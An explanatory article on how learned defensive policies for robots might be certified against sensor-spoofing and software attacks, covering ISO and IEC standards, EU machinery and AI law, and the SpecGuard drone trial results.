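# Certifying learned defensive policies for robots before field deployment

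## Learned defensive policies for robots and what a certificate claims

A learned defensive policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes to a response to an attack. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. The response might be to keep steering on reconstructed sensor data, restart a component, isolate that component from the rest of the robot, or stop. Certifying such a policy means establishing, before the robot is deployed in the field, that the policy meets stated requirements against stated attacks. As of October 2026, no standards body appears to have published a certification scheme for such policies. Research groups have trained several and tried some on real vehicles, but a manufacturer that wanted to field one today would have to build its case from requirements written for other purposes.

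### The control loop and the ways into it

A mobile robot runs the same loop many times a second. Its sensors measure its location by satellite positioning, its rotation with a gyroscope, and its surroundings with cameras or laser scanners. A state estimator merges these readings into one estimate of position, orientation and velocity, usually by predicting where the robot is and correcting the prediction with the new data. The controller compares that estimate with where the robot should be and computes a command, which the motors carry out.

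An attacker can interfere with a robot through its sensors without touching any software. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) lists the channels for drones and rovers: acoustic noise disturbs gyroscopes and accelerometers, a transmitter can send false satellite signals, projected images mislead the sensor that tracks motion over the ground, and electromagnetic signals corrupt a magnetometer. Suppose a drone is hovering and a false signal shifts its measured position five metres to the east. The estimator follows the reading, the controller computes a five-metre error, and the drone flies west to correct it. The drone ends up five metres from where it should be, while its log records it back at the hover point. A shift this large causes trouble at once and is fairly easy to notice. A stealthy attacker adds the error in small amounts, so the drone drifts out of its permitted area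 without any single reading looking wrong.

Attackers can also get in through a robot's software. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 papers on the security of humanoid robots and sorted 39 known attacks by the layer they target. Many robots pass messages between components over middleware such as ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System), where an intruder can inject commands or alter data in transit even if every sensor works perfectly. Attackers can also use firmware, over-the-air updates or the software supply chain, since a supplier's component may already contain malicious code. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid when they wrote, but they also found that few studies trace how an attack spreads from one subsystem to the next, and much of the physical damage would come from that spread.

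### Reinforcement learning when the state is hidden

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, the software that will become the policy) interacts with an environment in steps. At step *t* it observes the state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward *r*, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. For a drone under attack, the reward might rise as the drone nears its next waypoint and fall if it tilts too far or receives abrupt commands.

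Engineers choose the reward, and the responses emerge from training, so an assessor has no list of if-then rules to inspect. Learned policies are no longer unusual in robotics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), developers of humanoids now train neural networks in simulation to handle balance, coordination and collision avoidance together. A defensive policy has a harder task than these networks, which control the body under ordinary conditions, because it must act well when its inputs may be false.

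The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* mainly covers the easier case in which the agent observes the full state and acts alone. An attack on the sensors breaks both assumptions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives the standard formal model. The attacker replaces the true state *s* with an altered one, ν(*s*), chosen from a limited set around *s*. The policy then chooses its action from π(*a*|ν(*s*)), but the effect of that action depends on *s*. In the hovering example, the same reading can come from a drone that is in the right place or from one that is five metres to the west. The two cases require different commands, but the policy cannot distinguish them from the current reading.

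A deployed policy lacks information about the attack itself. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a learned drone controller, defines the full state as the pair ⟨*o*, *x*⟩. Here *o* contains the drone's position, speed and orientation as measured by its sensors, and *x* contains the sensor under attack, the corrupted quantities, the size of the false offset and the duration of the attack. A simulator can supply *x* during training, but *x* is unavailable in flight, so a second network learns to infer a summary of the situation from recent sensor readings. The policy can only be as good in the field as that inference, which the network learns from the attacks its developers thought to simulate.

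*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) points out that if the attacker follows a fixed strategy, even a random one, the defender faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a well-studied problem in which the state is hidden, so the agent must act on its history of observations. If the attacker can change strategy, the problem is a two-player game in which one player sees everything. A test against a fixed library of attacks therefore measures performance on the easier of these problems.

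### Recovery policies and incident-response policies

A recovery policy issues motion commands to keep the robot safe, and preferably on its mission, while its sensors are under attack. For example, when someone spoofs a drone's satellite signal, SpecGuard's policy steers the drone to keep it inside its geofence and above its minimum altitude.

An incident-response policy restarts, isolates or restores the robot's software and components, and affects motion only indirectly. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that returns a tampered component, such as a ground vehicle's brake, to its proper state so that the vehicle can keep driving.

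Recovery policies and incident-response policies need different tests. A recovery policy produces a stream of commands, and an assessor can judge it by the path the robot takes. An incident-response policy picks from a short list of actions, each with its own drawbacks, and a single choice may decide the outcome. Incident response on ordinary computer networks has the same structure. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained agents to keep an intruder out of a network's machines while reducing availability as little as possible.

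Most defensive policies also depend on an attack detector, a separate component that raises the alarm. The ARMOR controller is an exception because it flies the drone all the time, whether or not there is an attack. Madsen and colleagues assume that a working detector exists. Detectors can be simple. For example, the open-source autopilot PX4 can compare two satellite receivers and react when their horizontal positions differ by more than a set distance, five metres by default. A spoofer who shifts both receivers' positions by the same amount would presumably pass that check, and a policy triggered by the alarm would then never start.

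### How a response can do harm

On an office network, a mistaken response is mostly an inconvenience, such as someone losing access to a laptop for an afternoon. A robot has mass and momentum, so a mistaken response can cause physical damage, and there may be no harmless default.

Emergency actions on flying robots carry their own risks. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks them by severity: warning, hovering, returning home, landing, stopping the motors and terminating the flight. The kill switch stops all motors at once, and according to the manual, a vehicle in the air "will start to fall". Termination can release a parachute if the drone carries one, but PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* warns that it cannot be reversed. Dash and colleagues note in the SpecGuard paper that a drone that lands in response to an attack may come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's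 hands. Returning home requires a valid position estimate, which a satellite spoofer corrupts.

Cutting the power is often the safe choice for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, but legged robots have to balance actively. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, point out that losing power at any moment could make a humanoid fall, and that a humanoid with the power off and every joint braked is not necessarily safe, because the locked pose may be unstable. The humanoids in their data weigh 66 kilograms on average. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a manual for a legged robot, warns that the machine can still slide or roll on slopes, stairs and slippery floors after power-off.

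Incident-response policies can cause the same sort of accident indirectly. Madsen and colleagues imagine a light on a vehicle blinking oddly because an intruder is using it to leak data. Shutting down the computer that controls the light would stop the leak, but it might also stop other parts that depend on that computer and crash the vehicle.

A defensive action taken when there is no attack is a false activation, and if the action is severe enough, it can itself cause an accident. An attacker who cannot take control of a drone but can trigger its detector might also get the policy to bring the drone down. An assessor therefore has to test the policy both with and without an attack, and count doing nothing as a possible correct response.

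### Safety and security

Engineers use *safety* to mean the absence of harm from failure and *security* to mean the absence of harm from an adversary. The usual methods for showing each differ, mainly because failures such as a worn bearing occur at some rate, while attacks have no comparable rate. Prather and Keller describe how conventional safety ratings rest on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which suits random faults. An attacker chooses the moment and the weak point and, once a method works, can repeat it on every robot of the same model.

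A defensive policy is a matter of both security and safety, because it responds to security threats by moving the robot or changing components that its motion depends on. If the policy fails to counter a spoofed signal and the robot hits someone, a security failure has caused physical harm. The policy can also cause harm when there is no attack, for example if a faulty sensor triggers it and the robot falls on someone. A security team that tested only the first case and a safety team that analysed only random faults would both miss the second. Madsen and colleagues add the mission as a third concern, since a response that protects the vehicle by leaving it parked may defeat the purpose of sending it.

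### What a certificate is

A certificate is a claim that someone has checked against evidence and that holds only under stated conditions. The manufacturer makes the claim. Who checks it depends on the conformity assessment, which is the legal procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements. The manufacturer may check the claim itself for some products, but an independent body must do so for others. To give an example with invented figures, a claim specific enough to check might be that release 4.2 of a recovery policy lets a drone leave its permitted area in fewer than one attack in a hundred. This claim would cover one named drone with one named set of sensors, flying in winds below eight metres per second, against an attacker who can falsify one sensor at a time and cannot reach the software.

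The number is meaningless without every part of that. The versions, hardware, missions and weather are the operating conditions, and they can be narrow. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft, covers workplaces closed to the general public or with restricted access, and excludes airborne robots and hazards from extreme climates. The version is especially important for a learned policy because, if the manufacturer retrains the network after the assessment, the evidence applies to software that the robot no longer runs.

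A threat model describes the attacker. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, ask that it specify the attacker's objective, available attacks and knowledge. Existing work makes quite different assumptions. The SpecGuard attacker knows the vehicle's hardware and software but attacks only one sensor and does not compromise the onboard software. ARMOR's attacker works intermittently from fixed locations and cannot compromise actuators or onboard software. Madsen and colleagues assume an attacker who has already entered the system through the supply chain. A certificate for the SpecGuard or ARMOR drone policy would offer no protection against that attacker, however good the flight results. Huang and colleagues also show that an attacker who falsifies rewards can make the agent learn a harmful policy, so the threat model should state who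 could interfere with training.

Nyberg and colleagues report that their learned agents defended the network more efficiently overall than a hand-written rule and came closest to human operators. Such benchmark scores help in choosing between agents, but they don't show whether the best one is good enough to run unattended. A certificate needs a pass criterion, a threshold that the parties fix before testing begins. Otherwise, a manufacturer could set the threshold after seeing the results, at a level its agent already meets.

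*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) studies trials of robots and software agents against an attacker who may wait until the certificate is issued before acting. Its guarantee limits how often the procedure certifies a system that it should not, but doesn't give the probability that a particular certified system is safe. Suppose a procedure passes 5% of unsafe policies and 80% of safe ones, and manufacturers submit 900 unsafe policies and 100 safe ones. Then 45 unsafe and 80 safe policies pass, so 36% of the certificates belong to unsafe policies even though the procedure passed only 5% of the unsafe policies submitted. If a policy uses up its budget of trials without passing, the assessment is unresolved and doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

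An assessor who receives such a policy must therefore settle three questions. The first is which scenarios the tests must contain, given that the attacker chooses the real ones and that the policy's behavior also matters when there is no attack. The second is what counts as a pass, including which outcomes are required, at what rate and over how many trials, and which violations are never allowed. The third is how far a result about the policy applies to the robot, since the policy does not control the robot's detector, motors, software or surroundings.

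## What current robot certificates and laws examine

Testing companies issued several security certificates for industrial robots in 2026. Judging by the published descriptions, the companies checked how hard a robot is to break into, but not how well it acts during an attack. European law will eventually require more, but how much it requires of a learned defensive policy may depend on a term the law does not define.

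### Two security certificates

In February 2026 the testing company SGS verified DOBOT's CR 30H robots against the cybersecurity clauses of ISO 10218-1:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The CR 30H is a collaborative robot, or cobot, an arm designed to work near people. According to DOBOT (2026), it lifts 30 kilograms, reaches 1.8 metres and can turn a joint at 300 degrees per second, so a wrong movement could injure someone. SGS's *DOBOT's CR 30H Series Achieves ISO 10218-1:2025 Cybersecurity Compliance* (2026) lists six items that its laboratory in Guangzhou examined:

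- the threat model and the assessment of risks
- how the robot identifies users and limits what each may do
- whether its communications are protected
- whether its settings are safe from tampering
- how it controls its ports and other interfaces
- how it receives software updates

Every item on SGS's list except threat modelling is a barrier, which a tester can check by trying to get past it, for example with an update that has no valid signature or a command from an unknown user. These barriers would also protect a learned defensive policy, because an intruder who replaced the policy's network file would control every response the robot makes. But they wouldn't stop someone from shining a projector at the robot's camera, which doesn't require logging in, opening a port or installing anything. To test how the robot responds to such an attack, an assessor would have to feed it false readings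 and watch what the arm does, and SGS's list describes no such test. DOBOT's threat model may well mention attacks on sensors, but that wouldn't show how the robot responds to them.

Techman Robot (2026) announced on 6 October 2026 that another testing company, DEKRA, had certified its TM AI Cobot S Series to Security Level 2 of IEC 62443-4-2. IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control equipment. Techman's cobots have built-in cameras and use AI to interpret what they see, so false images are an obvious threat. The press release doesn't list the tests, but the standard sets out what an assessor must examine. Its requirements cover user authentication, control over what each user may do, integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. The requirement for timely response to events mostly concerns keeping and monitoring logs.

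The security level describes the attacker. At Level 2, the attacker acts deliberately but has simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation. At Level 4, the highest, the attacker has sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialist knowledge and high motivation. The attacker in the SpecGuard drone experiments knows the vehicle's hardware and software, which is more knowledge than a Level 2 attacker has.

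One requirement in IEC 62443-4-2 comes close to covering defensive policies. A component that controls a physical process must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when it cannot keep operating normally. For a robot arm, that state would usually be a stop, and an assessor can confirm that the component reaches it. A learned policy is useful when the right state depends on the situation, but an assessor cannot use this requirement to judge how the policy chooses among several states.

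KUKA reached this level before Techman, announcing the same certification in July for its iiQKA.OS2 operating system and KR C5 controller (KUKA, 2026). KUKA also says the system already meets two EU laws that do not yet fully apply, but the only security certificate it names is for IEC 62443-4-2.

A Korean law professor, writing in Newspim, argues that robot certification still centres on the physical machine. The professor says assessors may check collision force, emergency stops and motor limits, but do not adequately verify what happens when someone manipulates sensor data, alters the AI model or infects an update. This criticism is slightly too broad for the newest certificates, since SGS did examine updates. Nothing in the published accounts of the DOBOT, Techman and KUKA assessments contradicts the point about manipulated sensor data.

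### What each certificate attaches to

Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 covers a company's product development process, part 4-2 covers a component such as a robot controller, and part 3-3 covers a complete system such as a production line and its network. TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the development process of EUCHNER, a German company, at one address, and the certificate states that it does not imply approval of specific products. Universal Robots' *Cyber Security Management Certificate* is also a process certificate, but its download page lists individual arms such as the UR5e and UR20, so a buyer could mistake it for a certificate for those arms.

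All three would matter for a learned policy. An attacker who falsifies rewards damages the policy before the robot exists, so the main protection is a sound development process. A component certificate would cover the controller that runs the policy, and a whole-system assessment would have to consider who can reach that controller over the factory network. Someone could obtain all three without measuring how the policy responds to an attack.

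Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot together with its gripper, the objects it handles and the space around it. The robot vendor EVSINT says the 2025 edition replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" because safe work alongside people depends on the design of the application, not just the arm.

The same is true of a defensive response. Suppose a policy freezes an arm whenever it detects false sensor data. This is probably fine if the arm is carrying an empty tray across an open space, but if the arm has just pressed a worker against a table, freezing with the brakes on may keep the worker trapped. SGS verified the DOBOT arm under part 1, which cannot establish whether freezing is safe in a particular application, so the company that installs the arm would have to reassess a defensive policy for each application.

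### When a defensive policy becomes a safety function

A manufacturer has to decide early whether anyone relies on the policy for safety. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and could increase the risk if it fails. For example, a laser scanner performs a safety function when it cuts a robot's drive power because someone has stepped into the robot's path.

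ISO 13849-1 grades the parts of a control system that carry out a safety function by performance level, from *a* to *e*. Designers determine the required level from how badly a failure could injure someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Each level sets a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For level *d*, the default for industrial robots in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the range is one in ten million to one in a million. To claim a level, the manufacturer must also consider the circuit's structure, such as whether a second channel takes over if one fails, and the share of faults the circuit detects. Safety software must come from a controlled process of specification, review and testing.

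A warehouse robot might have the laser scanner just described and a learned policy that can also request a stop. If the scanner can always stop the robot regardless of the policy, the policy can only add stops, and the manufacturer can usually keep the policy outside the safety function. The manufacturer can't do this if the risk assessment relies on the policy, for example to keep the robot off a walkway while someone falsifies its position. The same is true if the policy is allowed to restart or isolate the computer the scanner depends on, because a wrong choice would then switch off the protection. The manufacturer would then have to show that the policy achieves the required performance level, or redesign the robot so that the policy can't interfere with the scanner.

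It is hard to see how anyone would calculate that level for a neural network. If an input leads a fixed network to give a dangerous command, the same input will probably do so again. The failure rate per hour therefore depends on how often such inputs occur, and during an attack the attacker decides how often they occur.

False activations are easier to assess, because a manufacturer can measure how often they occur. If a policy wrongly cut a drone's motors once in 10,000 hours, the rate would be a hundred times the upper limit for level *d*. A conventional calculation could easily leave this out, because it assumes that a stopped machine is safe and that an unnecessary stop is only a nuisance.

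### Robots that must balance

That assumption also fails for a robot that falls over when it loses power, and ISO has not yet published a safety standard for such robots in industry. According to the proposal for one, on the website of the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility; ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots with actively controlled stability; and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial settings.

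The planned standard is ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said at a conference covered by ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it in about May 2028. She said the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped together all robots that may fall when their power stops, however many arms, legs or wheels they have.

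According to DIN, the German standards body, a planned European version of the standard excludes some hazards, including severe conditions such as strong magnetic fields. An attacker who disturbs a robot's magnetometer might create such a condition deliberately, so even after publication the standard may give an assessor little guidance on that attack.

### The United States and China

Standards are voluntary, but Franklin argued that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification. This is roughly the situation in the United States, where the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specific to robots and manufacturers rely on industry standards instead. Synapse, a robotics blog, reports that the American standard ANSI R15.06 has been aligned with the new ISO 10218 since October 2025. Manufacturers also certify against ANSI/UL 1740. For example,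 an SGS certificate for four smaller DOBOT arms cites a 2019 revision of that standard. A learned defensive policy in an ordinary factory robot would apparently need no federal approval before sale.

China's national standard for industrial robots, GB 11291, is based on editions of ISO 10218 that predate the cybersecurity clauses. SGS tested the DOBOT arm in China, but against the international standard, and presents the result as preparation for global markets.

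### What three European laws will require

Three binding European Union laws matter for commercial robots: the Cyber Resilience Act, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026.

| Law | When it applies | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | The manufacturer, unless the product is on a list of more sensitive products |
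| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer, or an independent body for certain listed categories |
| AI Act requirements, carried over into the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | As under the Machinery Regulation |

Most of the robots in the published research fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes products designed for military or police purposes, such as the vehicles that Madsen and colleagues studied, and aeronautical products to the extent that aviation law covers the same requirements. It would cover a warehouse rover or a factory humanoid.

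The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers almost every product with software and a data connection. DEKRA (2026) describes it as broader than the Machinery Regulation, which is more closely tied to functional safety, and considers the two complementary. Under the Act, manufacturers must protect a product's essential functions even after an incident and limit the harm an incident can do. A defensive policy could be one way to meet these requirements, but the Act doesn't specify how effective a response must be.

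Its reporting rules already apply, including to products sold earlier. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Installing malicious firmware on a fleet of robots would clearly trigger this duty. It is less clear whether sending them a false satellite signal would trigger it, because such spoofing exploits the way positioning works rather than a flaw in the manufacturer's code.

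**The Machinery Regulation** replaces a 2006 directive and, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, applies from 20 January 2027. Its requirement on attacks is the most direct in the three laws. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The Regulation includes no threat model, so the manufacturer decides in its own risk assessment which attempts are foreseeable. The manufacturer must also protect safety-critical software against corruption and design the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software. The machine must keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years.

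Several other rules in the Machinery Regulation affect defensive policies. A machine must not start unexpectedly, but an incident-response policy could cause this by restarting a component at the wrong moment. A machine with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space. A recovery policy would have to stay within those limits even when the robot's position estimate may be false, which is difficult. The manufacturer must also make it possible to correct such a machine at all times and to record data on its safety-related decisions. Each record must be kept for a year, which would help investigators work out why the policy acted as it did after an attack.

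The Regulation's requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must instead come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could argue that nobody can yet guarantee safe behaviour under every sensor attack. An assessor would then need to know what the best available policies achieve, and that information currently comes mostly from research papers.

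The law presumes that a machine meets the requirements on protection against corruption and on control systems if it holds a certificate under an official EU cybersecurity scheme, as far as the certificate covers them. The Techman and KUKA announcements do not indicate that the companies' IEC 62443 certificates come from such a scheme.

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. If a customer retrains a policy and the robot now swerves more sharply when it detects an attack, this may increase the risk to people nearby, but it is not a substantial modification unless it requires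 such a device or measure. The Cyber Resilience Act has a wider definition, which covers changes after sale that affect compliance with its security requirements or alter the intended purpose.

**The AI Act** now applies to machinery indirectly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, moved machinery to the part of the Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, concludes that machinery manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The original Act already took a similar approach to drones covered by aviation law, requiring the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account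 when writing rules for them.

The requirements due by 2028 could matter more for defensive policies than anything in current certificates. They are to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The Act's cybersecurity article specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err. If the Commission carries that wording over, an assessor would have a legal basis for asking how a policy behaves on false sensor data. The wording would still not set the number of attacks to try or failures to allow.

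These requirements will apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a policy must first count as a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed that term to exclude systems that serve only performance, efficiency, automation or convenience. However, the amended Act treats any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, whatever the manufacturer intended it for. A policy whose malfunction could injure someone would therefore count even if its manufacturer described it as a way to finish missions on time.

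### Whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving"

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer normally assesses its own robot. The manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a member state, if the robot contains a system "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components with such behaviour among six higher-risk categories that need third-party assessment. When the system is built into the robot, this requirement applies only to that system, so an independent certificate under this rule would not cover the whole machine.

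Most manufacturers would presumably train a policy in simulation, fix its parameters and install it unchanged on every robot. It is an open question whether such a frozen policy is self-evolving. The AI Act classes a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment under the relevant product law. If a frozen policy is not self-evolving, a manufacturer that builds it into an ordinary robot could therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI requirements due by 2028.

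The Regulation has 38 numbered definitions, and "self-evolving behaviour" is not among them. Cristal Standards (2025) called the term a grey area and warned that it could apply more broadly than many technologists assume.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the manufacturer, because a network with fixed parameters does not evolve. Other passages of the Machinery Regulation also seem to refer to later changes in behaviour. One requires the risk assessment to include hazards that may arise during the product's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The list of safety components also has separate entries for software that ensures safety functions and for components with self-evolving behaviour, so the legislators evidently did not think that all safety software evolves.

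The rule's purpose supports a wider reading. The Regulation reserves independent assessment for products with a serious potential risk where, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Both conditions hold for a frozen policy that nobody can inspect line by line. "Self-evolving" can also mean that the behaviour arose through machine learning rather than from rules an engineer wrote, and "partially" allows this reading.

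Some defensive policies are harder to classify as self-evolving or not. The ARMOR drone controller takes recent sensor readings into account, so its response to the same reading can change with what came before, even while its parameters stay fixed. But many ordinary controllers also depend on past readings, and people don't normally call them self-evolving. On balance, the narrow interpretation, which would exclude such controllers, fits the text better, though a manufacturer that relied on it would be taking a legal risk until the Commission or a court clarifies the term.

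The same policy might need independent assessment when sold on its own but not when its developer builds it into a robot. If a supplier placed a frozen policy on the market as a "logic unit to ensure safety functions", another category in the Regulation, it could do its own assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard appears to exist for learned defensive policies, so the supplier would need a notified body to assess the policy.

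SGS reports that its experts helped DOBOT identify risks and improve the design. A notified body would have to be more detached, because the Machinery Regulation bars it from consultancy that may conflict with its independence. It would also have little guidance on what to test. Before the Omnibus passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers that, until harmonised standards appear, they must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology. For a learned defensive policy, the assessor and the manufacturer would have to work out the attack trials themselves.

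## Simulated attack trials and the scenarios they must cover

An assessor devising attack trials would probably begin in simulation. A simulated drone can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, and the assessor can repeat the same attack on the same flight with and without the defensive policy. The simulator also records the drone's true position, so the assessor can score a flight correctly even when the drone's own log is false. However, the result depends on which attacks, places and failures the testers included, and on what they counted. For example, the trials of SpecGuard, the 2024 recovery policy for drones and rovers, were extensive but still left a good deal out.

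### Twelve rules in temporal logic

Dash and colleagues took 12 of the limits that operators already set in autopilot software and rewrote them in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that vary over time. In this notation, G means a condition must always hold, and F means it must hold at least once in a given period. For example, keeping clear of obstacles becomes G(*distance to obstacle* > 5 m), and reaching a waypoint becomes F(*distance to waypoint* < 5 m) within a time window.

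Two of the rules require the drone to keep away from obstacles. The others require it to stay within 10 metres of its route, inside a geofence and between 10 and 20 metres above the ground, and to fly at 5 to 12 metres per second. It must pass within 5 metres of each waypoint and stay within an 8-metre radius when it circles. It must also take off at 2 metres per second or more and land at 0.5 metres per second or less. Seven of the rules apply to the rover. The researchers call three rules critical: avoiding collisions, staying near the route and staying inside the geofence.

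Rules like these suit a certificate because a program can check them at every moment of a flight, but someone also has to review the formulas. Taken literally, the minimum-altitude rule fails on every take-off, and the minimum-speed rule forbids hovering, which may be the safest response to some attacks. The researchers presumably applied those rules only in certain phases of flight, and a certificate would have to say which. The two obstacle rules, "avoid collisions" and "maintain distance from obstacle", have the same formula. Yet when a drone came too close to a building, the researchers called this a breach of the distance rule only. They may have counted a breach of the collision rule only when the drone hit something. A certificate would need separate limits for near misses and collisions.

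### From rules to a reward

SpecGuard's reward changes gradually, so the policy gets a signal as the drone approaches a wall. The simplest reward, one point for each rule obeyed and nothing for each rule broken, would not provide this signal. If *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, the reward for avoiding collisions is 2/(1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − 5))) − 1 when *d* is below 5, and 1 when it is above. If *m* is the distance from the route, the reward for staying near it is 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*m* − 10))) when *m* is below 10, and 0 beyond that. The constant *k* sets how steeply the reward changes, and the total reward is the sum over all the rules.

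Suppose *k* is 1 and the drone is 4 metres from a wall and 2 metres off its route. The collision rule gives −0.46 and the route rule gives almost 1, for a total of 0.54. If the drone moves 2 metres further from both the wall and the route, the total rises to about 2. The policy therefore learns to stray a little further from its route to avoid a collision. In 500 simulated flights without an attack, policies trained on this reward broke no rules, while policies trained on the all-or-nothing reward had a violation rate of about 25%.

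An assessor should not use the total reward as a measure of safety, because good scores on several minor rules can outweigh a bad score on a serious one. In the published equations, the rewards for take-off speed, landing speed and circling radius also appear to favour breaking those rules. This is probably a printing error, given the flights without violations, but an assessor would have to read the code to be sure.

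### Reconstructed states and an attack agent

A false satellite signal can shift a drone's measured position by up to 50 metres along each axis. Simulating every possible shift for every sensor and phase of flight would take too long, so SpecGuard uses state reconstruction to reduce the error the policy must handle. The software saves recent states while the drone flies normally. After an alarm, a diagnosis component identifies the sensor under attack, and the software replaces that sensor's data with an estimate based on the saved states and a model of how the drone moves. It keeps the data from the other sensors. In ten simulated missions, the mean squared error in position was 3.25 with reconstruction and 18.91 with the autopilot's usual method of merging sensor data.

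The saved states are reliable only if the detector raises the alarm before false data get into them. A slow, undetected attack could therefore also corrupt the reconstruction. Dash and colleagues reused the detector from their earlier work and did not measure its missed and false alarms again for SpecGuard.

SpecGuard's policy was trained first without attacks and then against an attack agent, a second learned policy that chooses which sensor to falsify, by how much and for how long. The attack agent receives the drone's state and SpecGuard's commands. It earns more reward for causing disruption, staying undetected, and attacking at difficult moments, such as near obstacles. Training alternates between the two policies, starting with the defender and keeping one fixed while the other is updated, until neither's average reward changes much.

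This exposes the policy to harder attacks than random ones. However, the evaluation used attack code from earlier research, which added constant, rising or falling errors to the sensor data. The results below therefore don't show how the policy would perform against an attacker who studies the finished version.

### Results of the SpecGuard trials

The researchers ran more than 18,000 simulated missions of one to five minutes each, in ten environments that included suburban streets, high-rise districts, a factory and a beach. They attacked six types of sensor: satellite receivers, optical-flow sensors (which track motion over the ground), gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers and barometers. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle finished its mission within 5 metres of the final waypoint.

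| Test | Missions | Rule violations | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, policy switched on by a false alarm | 500 | 0% | – |
| Overt attack on one sensor | 1,200 | 13.5% | 92.1% |
| Stealthy attack on one sensor | 1,200 | 14.83% | 90.41% |
| Satellite receiver and gyroscope attacked together | 600 | 24% | – |
| Trained in suburbs, tested among high-rises | – | 14.6% overt, 16.7% stealthy | – |
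| Trained among high-rises, tested in suburbs | – | 12.1% overt, 14.8% stealthy | – |
| Real drone | 20 | 10% | 90% |
| Real rover | 20 | 5% | 100% |

Without protection, every attack led to a violation. SpecGuard improved greatly on five earlier recovery methods, which had violation rates of 66.8% to 79.1% under overt attacks. It also had no collisions, even in missions where recovery failed. In one of those, the drone landed 7 metres from its target to keep away from two obstacles. That was probably the right choice for people nearby, though an operator might call the mission a failure.

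The recovery rate can also include unsafe flights. In the overt trials, 13.5% of missions broke a rule but only 7.9% failed to recover. If both figures count missions, at least 5.6% of missions broke a rule and still counted as successful recoveries. An assessor should therefore report violations and completed missions separately.

These results depended on both the learned policy and state reconstruction. Violations rose to 60.4% when the researchers kept reconstruction but returned steering to the original controller, and to 67.9% when they used a learned policy trained without reconstruction. An assessor would have to certify the policy and the reconstruction together, and require new trials if either changed.

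The tests in new environments are encouraging but narrow, because the drone, the simulator and the kinds of attack stayed the same. In the high-rise district, the policy sometimes passed too close to buildings on turns, and in the suburbs it broke altitude limits while avoiding trees. An average over both environments would hide these different failures.

### What the per-sensor figures mean

Dash and colleagues also report a violation rate for each type of sensor, and none exceeds 3.33%. These figures can't be the share of attacks on each type that succeed, because the overall rate is an average across the six types, and it was 13.5%.

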